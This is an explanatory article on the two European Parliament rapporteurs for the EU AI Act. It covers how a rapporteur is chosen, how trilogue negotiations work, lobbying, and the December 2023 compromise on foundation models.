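# The rapporteurs of the EU AI Act: what they did and why lobbyists sought them out

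## What does a rapporteur in the European Parliament do?

A rapporteur is the member of the European Parliament (MEP) whom a committee appoints to draft the Parliament's position on a proposed law and to lead its negotiators in talks with national governments over the text. Under the rules of procedure in force during the AI Act talks, the rapporteur's formal duty was to prepare the committee's report and present it to the full Parliament (European Parliament, 2023). Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, shared the role on the AI Act because two committees led the file together. The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List* (2023) for the committee vote on the Act names them both.

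EU law normally starts with a proposal from the European Commission, the Union's executive. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, must then approve an identical text, or the proposal fails. The treaties provide for up to three readings. The first has no deadline. At the second, each institution has three months, extendable by one, and the Parliament needs a majority of all its members to amend or reject the Council's text. If they still disagree, a conciliation committee with equal delegations from both sides seeks a joint text, which both institutions must approve at third reading. Most of these steps now go unused. According to the European Parliament's online guide *The Ordinary Legislative Procedure*, the two institutions settled every file of the 2019–2024 term at first reading or at "early second reading", where the Parliament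 accepts a Council text that the two have already agreed on.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It is a regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. It sorts AI systems by what they are used for and how much harm that use could do. The Act bans a few uses outright, such as certain kinds of social scoring. It allows high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps police weigh evidence, but their makers must first manage the risks, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Chatbots and similar systems have lighter disclosure duties, because users have to know they are dealing with a machine. Spam filters and most other software carry hardly any new duties. Lists and definitions separate these classes, so an MEP who adds a use to the high-risk list, or removes one, changes which companies bear the costs. General-purpose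 AI models fit the scheme badly because they have no single use, and the final Act gives them duties of their own.

### How a file finds its rapporteur

When a proposal reaches a committee, the Parliament's political groups, which are alliances of national parties, compete to lead the work on it. Each group has a coordinator who in effect leads its members on the committee. Häge and Ringe (2020), in *Top-down or bottom-up?*, describe the contest as an auction in which coordinators bid with points that their groups receive in proportion to their seats. The winning group supplies the rapporteur.

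In an invented committee of 50 members, group A has 20 seats, B has 15, C has 10 and D has 5. Each group gets two points per seat, so A starts with 40, B with 30, C with 20 and D with 10. Three files come up, one big digital law and two minor ones. A bids no more than 15 for the digital law because it wants to save points for later in the year. B stops at 17. C cares about this law more than any other and takes it for 19. That leaves C with one point, and A takes the second file for 8 and D the third for 6. A group with a fifth of the seats can therefore lead the most important law of the year if it gives up nearly everything else.

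These are customs that the Parliament's Rules of Procedure do not set out. Yordanova, a political scientist who has studied how the groups divide up reports, argues that this ambiguity can lead to breaches of the norm that each group should get its proportional share. In 2025, MEPs on both the left and the right complained that no bidding had taken place for the files on the EU's next research programme and a new competitiveness fund. Science|Business' *Controversy erupts over how rapporteurs for FP10 and the European Competitiveness Fund were chosen* reports that Paolo Borchia of the right-wing Patriots for Europe group accused the centre-right EPP, the Social Democrats (S&D) and the liberal Renew group of sharing out the roles in a private deal. Christian Ehler, the EPP member who got the main research file, answered that the committee had followed its established working methods. The committee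 upheld the deal by 50 votes to 37. The three groups had a majority anyway, which may be why the protesters spoke more about the spirit of the procedure than about the result.

Once a group has won a file, its coordinator is almost completely free to choose the rapporteur. Obholzer, Hurka and Kaeding compared the reports that MEPs received in the 2009–2014 term with the positions of their national parties, and found that coordinators tended to pick MEPs whose parties were close to their own on European integration. For binding laws under the ordinary procedure, their statistical model predicts 0.1 reports per half-term for an MEP from the coordinator's own national party and 0.02 for one at the greatest observed distance. Being close to the middle of the group, the committee or the whole Parliament made no such difference. The choice of rapporteur therefore reflects the preferences of one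 coordinator, which may not be typical of the Parliament.

The internal market committee (IMCO) and the civil liberties committee (LIBE) handled the AI Act jointly, which is less usual. The Parliament's president and group leaders ordered this, as they can when a subject is of major importance and falls inseparably within the remit of several committees. Under this procedure, each committee brings its own rapporteur, the rapporteurs write a single draft report, and the committees vote on it together. Almost everyone calls Benifei and Tudorache "co-rapporteurs", although the current rules of the European Parliament (2025) reserve that word for the exceptional case of up to three rapporteurs on one file, and exclude reports that committees draw up jointly. In practice, their position was much the same as that of co-rapporteurs, because IMCO and LIBE had the rights of a lead committee only when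 they acted together, so neither rapporteur could take the file forward alone.

### From draft report to final vote

The rapporteur's first advantage is writing before other members do. The European Parliament's *Handbook on the Ordinary Legislative Procedure* (2020), the edition in use during the AI Act talks, calls the rapporteur the first member to propose amendments to the Commission's text, which happens in the draft report. Some rapporteurs circulate a working document beforehand to sound out colleagues and outside interests, and lobbyists have good reason to make contact by then. Once the rapporteur has presented the draft, any MEP may table amendments until a deadline if a committee member co-signs. Large laws attract many amendments, and the draft voting list for the AI Act ran to 351 pages.

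No committee could settle that many amendments by debating them one at a time, so the rapporteur and shadow rapporteurs sort them in "shadows meetings". Each political group that did not get the file may appoint a shadow rapporteur to follow it, negotiate for the group and monitor the rapporteur. Häge and Ringe interviewed MEPs, assistants and group advisers about how shadows are chosen, and found that most volunteer. Coordinators step in mainly when two members want the same file. Respondents described "go-to" people for particular subjects, including one known as "the carbon capture guy". The rapporteur and shadows try to merge rival amendments into compromise amendments, single texts that enough groups can support. Compromise amendments may be submitted after the general deadline, so the rapporteur and shadows can keep drafting when everyone else has to stop.

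The committee then votes by simple majority, and each member's vote is recorded. If it wants to negotiate with the Council at this stage, a majority of all its members must agree, and the decision is announced at Parliament's next session. One-tenth of MEPs, or political groups that together have that many members, can force a vote of the full Parliament. If they don't request one, the committee's report becomes the mandate that binds Parliament's negotiating team. Challenges rarely succeed. In the 2019–2024 term, MEPs challenged 20 of the 187 committee mandates for first-reading talks and overturned none.

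After the negotiations, any deal goes back to the committee for a single vote and then to the full Parliament, normally for another single vote on the whole text. MEPs can ask to vote on amendments instead, but passing one reopens the deal with the Council. Members who did not take part in the negotiations therefore have little choice but to accept or reject the deal as a whole.

### Inside a trilogue

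The negotiations take place in trilogues, closed meetings of the Parliament, the Council and the Commission. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues, which began in the early 1990s as an informal aid to a cumbersome procedure. Del Monte's *Understanding trilogue*, a briefing for MEPs from the Parliament's research service, describes how the institutions gradually wrote rules for them.

The Parliament and the Council take turns hosting and chairing the negotiations. The committee chair or a vice-chair presides over the Parliament's team, and the rapporteur leads it. In practice, the chair may handle general questions while the rapporteur defends the Parliament's position on the file. Shadow rapporteurs from every political group that wants to take part also sit in the team. The member state holding the six-month rotating presidency negotiates for the Council, usually through its ambassador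 or deputy ambassador to the EU, and it generally wants to close files before its turn ends. The Commission explains technical points and suggests compromises. It is supposed to be an honest broker between the other two, but Del Monte cites an expert who argued in 2020 that it often behaves like a negotiator defending its own proposal.

Everyone in the trilogue negotiations works from a four-column document. The first three columns hold the Commission's proposal, the Parliament's mandate and the Council's position. The fourth starts out largely empty, and the negotiators fill it, provision by provision, with wording that the Parliament and the Council can provisionally accept. Staff from the three institutions prepare much of this wording in technical meetings and leave the disputed points to the politicians. The line between technical and political meetings is blurry, since a definition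 that looks technical can decide whom a law covers. Researchers have also described a third layer of bilateral contacts between political and technical staff alongside the official meetings. After each trilogue, the rapporteur or the chair must report back to the committee or, if it cannot meet in time, to the group coordinators.

In the 2019–2024 term the institutions held 973 trilogue meetings. Of 415 files under the ordinary procedure, 118 needed none, and the others averaged a little over three each. LIBE, one of the two committees that handled the AI Act, took part in 164 of the meetings, more than any other committee. The Parliament and the Council adopted 86 per cent of proposals at first reading, usually after a trilogue deal, and the remaining 14 per cent at early second reading.

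Critics object that the decisive bargaining happens where voters cannot watch it. In 2015 Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, opened an inquiry into the talks. She found no maladministration, but urged the institutions to publish meeting dates, opening positions and agendas before the talks or soon after they begin. She accepted that publication of the four-column document could wait until the file had closed. In a separate inquiry into the Council, which began in 2017, she did find maladministration, because the Council failed to record systematically which governments took which positions and routinely marked documents for internal use.

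The courts went further than O'Reilly on the four-column document. In 2015 an applicant named De Capitani asked the Parliament for the tables from trilogues then under way. It released five in full and two only in part, and De Capitani sued. In 2018 the EU's General Court treated trilogues as an integral part of lawmaking, subject to the ordinary rules on public access. An institution may still refuse to release a document from live negotiations, but it has to examine each request separately and show a specific, foreseeable danger to the decision-making, not just a hypothetical one. The Court also remarked that lawmakers mostly adopt trilogue deals without substantial change. Publishing the tables afterwards is therefore of little use to anyone who hopes to influence the outcome.

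The institutions also have a case for negotiating in private, because negotiators need to be able to try out an offer and withdraw it, which is harder once the public has read it. The European Parliament's handbook adds that regular trilogues have made matters more open inside the Parliament, because every group can attend and see the papers. That is fair, but it doesn't address outsiders' complaint. Even the internal safeguard is imperfect. Del Monte mentions a 2019 study according to which negotiating teams did not always report back to their committees and sometimes said little of substance when they did. An Ombudsman inquiry that opened in October 2023, while the AI Act was still in trilogue, concluded that the Council and the Commission were still refusing access to documents more broadly than the case law permits.

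### How much power the role carries

Drafting the Parliament's report does not guarantee a rapporteur the law they want. In *The policy impact of leadership in committees*, Costello and Thomson (2010) tested what best explains the opinions that the Parliament adopts, and when the rapporteur's own views influence them. The strongest factor was the position of the median MEP, the member who would stand in the middle if all of them lined up from one end of an issue to the other. No majority can form at either end without that member, so a rapporteur whose position is far from the middle risks losing the vote. The result agrees with the informational theory of legislatures, in which a chamber delegates work to specialists for their knowledge but keeps the final say.

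Costello and Thomson did find that rapporteurs had influence of their own under the consultation procedure, in which the Parliament only gives advice, and in early agreements, in which the Parliament and the Council strike a deal at the start of the process. In both, national interests drove the rapporteurs more than the interests of their European political groups. Early agreement has since become the normal way to pass an EU law, so one would expect today's rapporteurs to matter more than the study's main finding suggests. But the Parliament has also tightened its control over negotiations. Since 2012 its rules have fixed the make-up of the negotiating team, with a place for the shadow rapporteurs, and later reforms strengthened the full house's control over mandates. The 2010 study predates these changes, so it is hard to say how much of the influence it found in early agreements remains.

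A second study, *The nexus of bicameralism* (Costello and Thomson, 2011), examined whether the choice of rapporteur affects how well the Parliament does against the Council. It treats the talks as a "two-level game", in which a negotiator bargains with an opponent but must also reach a deal that their own side will accept. The evidence supports the idea that rapporteurs get more from the Council when they can credibly say that the Parliament would vote a compromise down. A strict mandate can therefore help rapporteurs in the talks, even though it limits what they may do.

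Shadow rapporteurs limit them too. Steinecke (2022), in *Shadows as leaders?*, analysed statistically which of 1,524 committee amendments succeeded, taking into account who had sponsored them. The study found that shadows shaped the committee's report, and so the likely mandate for trilogue, and could hold the rapporteur in check. But a successful amendment does not prove that its sponsor changed anyone's mind, because shadows may put their names to texts that already have a majority behind them. The committee report is also only the Parliament's opening position, and the Council can still bargain parts of it away.

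Shadow rapporteurs can also check the rapporteur during trilogues. Häge and Ringe cite a case, which the political scientists Judge and Earnshaw documented in 2011, in which a rapporteur refused to go along with the other groups during negotiations with the Council. The shadows formed a coalition and sidelined the rapporteur.

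## How did Benifei and Tudorache build the Parliament's position?

Benifei and Tudorache became the Parliament's rapporteurs for the AI Act in December 2021. Benifei, a member of Italy's Democratic Party, sat with the Social Democrats and represented IMCO. Tudorache, who had entered the Parliament in 2019 with the Romanian alliance USR PLUS, sat with Renew and represented LIBE. He was also a vice-president of Renew and chaired the Parliament's special committee on AI, according to the IEAI, an ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich. Special committees study a subject for a limited time and cannot amend laws, so the post gave him no formal say over the Act, but he already knew the subject when he became rapporteur.

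Before their committees' first joint meeting, Benifei and Tudorache announced similar aims, which the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) quotes. Benifei wanted to protect citizens and consumers while encouraging innovation, especially by small firms and start-ups. He argued that people would take up AI more readily if they trusted it. Tudorache spoke of a balance between fundamental rights and Europe's competitiveness. They disagreed later, over particular uses of AI.

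### Which committees would lead

The Parliament had first referred the proposal to IMCO alone, in June 2021, and four other committees objected. According to the European Parliament's *Pöytäkirja* (2022), the Finnish edition of IMCO's minutes, LIBE asked to lead jointly, the legal affairs committee (JURI) and the industry committee each challenged IMCO for the lead, and the culture committee wanted a formal share of the work. Talks failed, and in October the committee chairs recommended that IMCO lead together with JURI, which would have left LIBE a smaller part. The Parliament's president and group leaders overrode that advice on 1 December and paired IMCO with LIBE. The dispute had lasted seven months, according to Table.Media's *AI regulation* (2021).

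The decision put a committee whose remit includes policing and privacy in charge of a law that would regulate face recognition. JURI kept exclusive powers over some provisions, and its own rapporteur on the Act was Axel Voss, a German member of the EPP. Voss wanted a short list of high-risk systems, as Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Axel Voss expects intense discussions in European Parliament* reported in 2022. The draft might well have started out differently if JURI had won the joint lead, though nobody can know whom it would have appointed. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Committees' dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament*, reported that the two committees that led on the Act had also won joint leadership of the work on amending the finished law, after another quarrel.

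Joint leadership also brought more people into the negotiations, because each committee had its own shadow rapporteurs. The signatures on a letter about AI rules by Voss, Clune and colleagues (2025) include several of them. Voss shadowed the file for the EPP in LIBE and Deirdre Clune did so in IMCO, while Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim van Sparrentak did the same for the Greens. Each rapporteur's own group also had a shadow in the other committee, with Petar Vitanov for the Social Democrats in LIBE and Svenja Hahn for Renew in IMCO. Benifei complained to Daily Sabah that "you have to talk to some 20 MEPs every time."

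### The joint draft and the amendments

In their *Draft Report on the proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament* (2022), Benifei and Tudorache proposed 309 amendments to the Commission's text. They said the draft held only the points on which they "could easily agree". Even so, they wanted to ban predictive policing, which the Commission had classed only as high-risk, because they thought it incompatible with the presumption of innocence. They added to the high-risk list systems that influence voters, count ballots, sort emergency patients or decide who qualifies for health and life insurance. They also proposed letting the Commission step in when an infringement affected at least three member states.

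Some of the draft's changes also helped industry. The Commission had asked for training data free of errors, and the rapporteurs made this an aim for developers to pursue as far as possible. They also clarified who is responsible when a customer holds the data and the developer supplies only the software. They said most of these clarifications answered concerns that companies had raised.

Other MEPs then had until 1 June 2022 to table amendments, and IMCO and LIBE members produced more than 3,300, according to Table.Media's *AI Regulation* (2022). Tudorache also sought changes beyond the draft he had written with Benifei. Parltrack, a website that collects the Parliament's data, lists 361 amendments under his name, starting at number 311, just after the last joint amendment.

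One early dispute was over how to define AI. According to CEPA's *Europe's Artificial Intelligence Debate Heats Up*, the left wanted a broad definition so that the law would not become outdated quickly, while the EPP insisted on the OECD's definition. Schyns (2023) reports in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, written for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, that MEPs settled on a narrower definition than the Commission's, modelled on that of the US standards institute NIST, but made clear that it included general-purpose AI. This gave the EPP most of the wording it wanted while still covering the systems the left most wanted to regulate.

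### Biometric surveillance

The Commission had proposed limits on police use of "real-time" remote biometric identification, in which software compares people in a live camera feed with a database. When Benifei and Tudorache explained their joint draft, they described only one addition to the prohibited list, predictive policing, and did not mention a wider ban on biometric identification. The draft left out whatever they could not easily agree on, so biometric identification was probably one of the harder subjects.

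By May 2023 Parliament's text went much further than the Commission's. It banned all real-time identification in publicly accessible spaces, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. It allowed identification from recorded footage only to prosecute serious crimes, and only with a judge's authorisation. It also banned systems that sort people by traits such as ethnicity or religion, and the indiscriminate scraping of faces from the internet to build databases. Police, border guards, employers and schools could not use emotion recognition.

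The EPP opposed the ban on biometric identification, so the groups left it out of the general compromise and voted on it separately, as Benifei explained before the committee vote in Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament*. They had a firm deal on the rest, which an MEP quoted in Digital Watch's *European Parliament moves closer to adoption of AI Act* (2023) said all groups had to support without tabling alternatives. EPP members could therefore oppose the ban and still vote for the rest of the law, so the rapporteurs did not have to drop the ban to keep their support. The ban survived both the committee and plenary votes.

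The right and the liberals made gains elsewhere. Under the compromise, a system with a listed use would count as high-risk only if it also posed a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. A company that thought its system harmless would have to notify regulators and could face penalties if it had classified the system wrongly, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy (2023). In the other direction, organisations would have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using high-risk systems, and employers would have to consult workers' representatives. Hahn told Reuters that conservative and left-wing MEPs had been forced to meet halfway (Insurance Journal, *Legislation to Govern AI Takes Another Step in Europe*, 2023). That seems a fair description of the package, except on biometrics, where the EPP lost.

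### Rival plans for general-purpose AI

General-purpose AI divided the groups along similar lines. Benifei and Tudorache had written in 2022 that the law should not exempt it in advance, but this left open which company should carry the duties. Suppose one company builds a language model and another turns it into software that ranks job applicants, a high-risk product. Schyns reviewed the groups' amendments and found that they differed widely in how they would have divided the work between the two companies.

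The Greens and the Left wanted any system with "undetermined or indeterminate" uses to count as high-risk. The builder of the language model would then have had to meet the full set of requirements before anyone used the model for hiring. Renew wanted the original builder to be responsible only for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the recruitment company for the rest. The EPP asked somewhat more of the builder than Renew did, adding risk management, data governance and transparency in a limited assessment. The right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) proposed that being general-purpose should not by itself bring a system under the Act, so the builder would have had no obligations under it.

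Both sides had a real concern. A recruitment company cannot easily inspect the data behind a model that someone else trained, which is a reason to put duties on the builder. But the builder cannot foresee every use, and many uses are harmless, so applying the full high-risk regime to every model would burden much ordinary software. The groups had not agreed when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

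### What changed after ChatGPT

Early in 2023 the rapporteurs proposed adding certain text generators to the high-risk list. The idea predated ChatGPT, although AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, called the proposal a reported "last-minute addition". In April 2022 Benifei and Tudorache had already listed systems that, with little human input, produce complex text "that would falsely appear to a person to be human-generated and authentic". Their examples included news articles, novels and scientific papers, and a companion entry covered deepfakes of real people. By 2023, more people were using such systems.

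According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, Voss objected that the proposal "would make numerous activities high-risk that are not risky at all". He had a point about the wording, because the entry covered any text that a reader might mistake for a person's work, whatever its purpose. A program that drafted routine articles would have been classed as high-risk, like software that screens job applicants. The entry also fit the concern behind it poorly, since the same model can write a harmless summary or give a patient bad advice.

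Tudorache did not at first expect the Act to deal with AI models themselves. In February 2023 he called generative AI "another discussion" that the law would probably not take up, according to Coulter and Mukherjee's *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*. But in mid-March he and Benifei presented a proposal on general-purpose AI, as Fortune's *Regulators are coming for OpenAI but slowly* (2023) reported. Lobbying on AI peaked that month, though the timing alone does not show that it changed the text. MEPs then postponed the committee vote planned for 26 April because of ChatGPT and similar systems, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT*.

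The decisive drafting took 11 days. On 17 April, the dozen or so MEPs negotiating the Act published an open letter calling for action on very powerful AI (European Parliament, 2023). They described the Act as a tool for specific high-risk uses and argued that powerful general-purpose systems needed complementary rules. That day, Benifei and Tudorache also proposed that companies disclose the copyrighted material used to train generative systems, according to four people present who spoke to Coulter and Mukherjee. The idea won support across parties. Voss, a conservative whose side usually favoured lighter rules, wanted to go further and make companies ask rights holders for permission, but the others rejected that as too restrictive.

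Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reports, citing people close to the talks, that the rapporteurs had deleted the high-risk entry by 26 April. They replaced it with separate duties for the companies that build the underlying models. Hahn praised the result as friendly to innovation because it asked for transparency and quality instead of applying the high-risk label. Tudorache said he was surprised at how easily the groups had converged. Much of the argument had taken place earlier, however. Uuk (2026) recalls in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Future of Life Institute, which employs Uuk and campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, had warned of the gap in August 2021. On this account, ChatGPT made the issue politically urgent, and the amendments of 2022 support that account.

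### What Article 28b required

The Parliament called the underlying models "foundation models", a term from a Stanford University paper. The Parliament defined them as AI models "trained on broad data at scale", "designed for generality of output", and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The text defined general-purpose AI systems separately, as Fieldfisher's *The proposed regulation of AI foundation models and generative purpose AI* shows. These were systems that people can use for many applications beyond those the makers specifically designed them for. The new Article 28b applied to foundation models.

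Under the text that the European Parliament adopted, the provider of a foundation model had to do the following before releasing it:

- Show through design, testing and analysis that it had identified and reduced the risks it could reasonably foresee to health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment, and document those it could not remove.
- Use only datasets under suitable data governance, which meant examining the sources and possible biases and correcting for them.
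- Achieve appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility (how readily people can correct the model), safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life, and assess them by suitable methods such as evaluation with independent experts.
- Apply standards for saving energy and resources once these existed, and build in ways to measure and log consumption.
- Write extensive technical documentation and clear instructions for companies building on the model.
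- Set up a quality management system to ensure and document compliance.
- Register the model in an EU database.

Providers also had to keep the technical documentation available to national authorities for ten years after release. In addition, providers of models used in generative AI had to meet the Act's transparency rules for systems that interact with people, build in adequate safeguards against output that breaks EU law, and publish a sufficiently detailed summary of their use of copyrighted training data. Agence Europe reported fines of up to €10 million or 2 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

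Article 28b left the recruitment company in the earlier example with duties of its own. Under Article 28, a company that substantially modified a general-purpose system so that it became high-risk took on the duties of a high-risk provider, and the original provider had to give it the necessary information and technical help. These rules kept much of what Renew and the EPP had wanted, but gave the model's builder more duties than Renew's amendment would have. The Parliament's press release described exemptions for open-source AI components, but Article 28b expressly covered models released under free and open-source licences.

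### The votes and the criticism

IMCO and LIBE adopted the report on 11 May 2023 by 84 votes to 7, with 12 abstentions. The full Parliament followed on 14 June with 499 votes in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. This vote gave the rapporteurs a mandate for the trilogues. Very few members voted against it, but nearly one in six of those who took part abstained.

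The Commission's proposal had no duties for foundation models. The Council's position of December 2022 applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that might be put to high-risk uses. But Schyns notes that it left the Commission to decide which requirements, after a consultation and an impact assessment, at least a year and a half later. The Parliament wrote the duties into the law itself and applied them to the model whatever its eventual use. Its rules on energy logging and on summaries of copyrighted data also applied whether or not a model was classed as high-risk. The Future of Life Institute (2023) welcomed the Parliament's version for placing most of the responsibility on the builders.

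Digital rights campaigners thought Article 28b was too weak. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, said that it covered these systems only "to a limited extent" and was much narrower than the earlier work on general-purpose AI. The wording partly supports this complaint. The article repeatedly referred to "appropriate" levels and methods without defining them, and it listed the use of independent experts as one possible way to check a model, so a provider could argue that its own tests were enough.

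Companies thought the Parliament's rules were too burdensome. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would leave the EU if it could not comply, but later withdrew the threat. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and an adviser to the French start-up Mistral AI, argued that the rules would in effect ban European language models. He also helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate costs and liability. A Stanford study cited by Corporate Europe Observatory found that existing providers largely fell short of the Parliament's requirements, especially on copyrighted data and energy use. Much of that shortfall concerned information that companies had not disclosed, which is weaker evidence that they could not comply. The worry about smaller developers was better supported by the text, because Article 28b set no threshold of size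 or computing power, so a start-up with a modest foundation model would have had the same duties as Google.

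## What did the two rapporteurs do in the fight over foundation models?

Benifei and Tudorache began negotiating with the Council on 14 June 2023, straight after the plenary vote. The early trilogues dealt mostly with less controversial parts of the Act, and foundation models became a main subject only in October. By then the negotiators were moving away from treating all foundation models the same, large or small, as Article 28b did.

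Spain, which held the Council presidency, outlined a tiered approach in a note to national ambassadors dated 17 October, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Council of the European Union, 2023). All providers of foundation models would document their training and test results and give information to companies building on their models. Providers of "very capable" models would also have to assess and reduce risks and submit to red-teaming, in which outside testers try to make a model misbehave. A third set of duties would cover general-purpose systems with very many users, provisionally defined as 10,000 businesses or 45 million individuals. The presidency acknowledged that nobody could yet measure capability reliably, so it proposed using the amount of training computation as a stand-in.

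Tudorache accepted that the rules on foundation models needed narrowing. The day before the 24 October trilogue, he told Fleming-Jones that he saw no scenario in which the rules would disappear (*EU AI Act trilogue to wrangle foundation models, governance issues*). He thought the open question was which models they should cover, and that any definition had to include the model behind ChatGPT.

Accounts of that trilogue differ. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *European trilogue session on EU AI Act concludes with questions remaining* (2023) reported agreement on the tiers, but not on the criteria for a "high-impact" model. According to a Council of the European Union note of 24 November, the negotiators agreed nothing on foundation models at that stage. The negotiators may well have liked the idea of tiers without committing to it, so the governments were still free to object.

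The presidency circulated a draft of the duties in early November. On 7 November it added a supervision plan, under which the Commission alone would enforce certain model rules and could demand access to a model, according to Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023). The next day, the offices of Benifei and Tudorache sent other MEPs a written reaction with a first set of criteria for identifying the most powerful models. They were still working out the details of a tiered system two days before the talks broke down.

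### France, Germany and Italy object

In a Council working group on 9 November, several governments spoke against any regulation of foundation models, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk*. The next day, the Parliament's representatives walked out of a technical meeting because the presidency had no clear mandate, Table.Media reported. The walkout made tactical sense, since the presidency could not commit the governments and any concession to it might have gained the Parliament nothing. Kai Zenner, an adviser to Voss, told IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that when he left the room he gave the Act at most a 10 per cent chance. Five days later he put it at 50 per cent.

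On 18 November, Italy, France and Germany set out their alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They wanted "mandatory self-regulation" through a code of conduct. Developers would publish technical sheets, or model cards, describing a model's intended uses and the results of bias studies. A European body would draw up guidelines, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. There would be no penalties at first. Euractiv (2023) reported that sanctions would follow only after systematic breaches of the code and an assessment of their impact.

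Under the Council's voting rules, France, Germany and Italy could have blocked the Act with the support of one more government. A law needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. The three countries have roughly 47 per cent between them, but blocking a law takes at least four states.

Rinke reported for Reuters, in *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation*, that the three governments opposed "un-tested norms" and argued that the risks lay in the uses of AI, which the Act already regulated. Their argument is a reasonable objection to treating every model as dangerous, but it leaves the recruitment company in the earlier example dependent on the model's developer for information. A model card might supply that information, but the developer would face no immediate penalty for a poor one.

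The three governments also wanted to protect European companies. According to The Decoder, an earlier proposal would have made the code binding only on large providers, mostly American ones, and the governments feared that customers would then trust smaller European providers less. This is an argument for applying the same rules to everyone, but it is consistent with concern about the burden on start-ups only if those rules are light.

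### Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Google

France and Germany argued that the proposed rules would hurt home-grown companies such as Mistral, IAPP reported. Mistral had good access to the French government. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, and its adviser Cédric O, a former minister, both sat on the expert committee on generative AI that the government set up in September 2023.

On 24 October, Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models, publicly accepted more regulation of models than the German government did less than four weeks later. It signed a statement, European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), which rejected the computing threshold and complained of bureaucracy but did not oppose tiers. The statement proposed documentation and internal red-teaming for all models, and also external red-teaming, risk mitigation and independent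 audits for closed models.

Google (2023) was closer to the governments' eventual position. In an October paper, it recommended confining the rules to general-purpose systems used in high-risk applications, with a separate code of practice for developers of the most advanced models. It also rejected thresholds based on computing power or user numbers. Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023) blamed the deadlock on the large technology companies. The resemblance between Google's proposals and the governments' position is consistent with that, but governments keen to promote their own AI industries could have reached the same position without Google. The evidence that European start-ups mattered is stronger, because governments cited the start-ups' interests in their arguments.

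### The Parliament's answer

MEPs rejected the joint paper. The shadow rapporteurs postponed a meeting planned for 20 November by a day, Table.Media reported, and an unnamed Parliament official told Euractiv that the paper was "a declaration of war". On 15 November, three days before the paper, Benifei had said that leaving the model rules to a future AI body and to later Commission acts might end the deadlock, but that this was "not the desired scenario".

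By 27 November the Parliament's negotiators had a counter-offer, which Agence Europe's *AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* describes. They would accept the code of conduct the governments wanted if the law also contained basic duties for all models, such as passing technical information to the companies that used them. Models posing systemic risks would face binding rules on testing, cybersecurity and environmental impact, and the criteria for identifying them could change with the technology.

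At that day's meeting, the presidency said it did not intend to go beyond codes of practice. But its written compromise, which the Council of the European Union circulated on 28 November, put "very limited obligations" into the law and let companies use the codes to show that they complied. The presidency then asked the national ambassadors whether they could accept this. The compromise's structure was close to the Parliament's offer, although the presidency had set a high threshold for the stricter rules.

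### The deal of December 2023

The last trilogue opened on the afternoon of 6 December and ran for 22 hours before a break. The negotiators settled the rules for foundation models in that first session. After resuming on 8 December, they reached a deal on the whole Act shortly before midnight.

The final text presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took a total of more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second. Together the chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and pass the threshold after about 29 days. The presidency's November draft had set the threshold at 10^26, which the same chips would take more than nine months to reach. Lowering it brought more models under the strict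 rules.

A company whose model exceeds the threshold can try to show that the model does not pose systemic risks, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. Both options matter because computation is a rough measure. Kutterer points out in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024) that small models trained on more and better data can already outperform larger ones, so the threshold will become less accurate over time. The European AI Forum had gone too far when it denied any correlation between computation and capability, since the most capable models of 2023 were among those trained with the most computation.

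| Subject | Parliament's Article 28b | Three governments' paper | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All foundation models | All foundation models, through a code | All general-purpose AI models, with extra duties for those posing systemic risk |
| Assessing and reducing risks | All models | No legal duty | Systemic-risk models only |
| Testing | All models, by suitable methods | Results of bias studies in model cards | Evaluation and adversarial testing for systemic-risk models |
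| Cybersecurity | All models | No legal duty | Systemic-risk models only |
| Documentation for regulators and customers | All models | Model cards | All models, except open-source ones without systemic risk |
| Training data | Check sources and correct for bias | No legal duty | Describe the data in the documentation |
| Copyright | Summary of protected training data, for generative AI | No legal duty | Copyright policy and public summary of training content |
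| Energy | Log consumption and apply efficiency standards | No legal duty | Record energy use in the documentation |
| Serious incidents | No specific duty | No legal duty | Report them, for systemic-risk models |
| Quality management and registration | Both, for all models | No legal duty | Neither, but the Commission lists systemic-risk models |
| Maximum fine | €10 million or 2 per cent of turnover | None at first | €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover |

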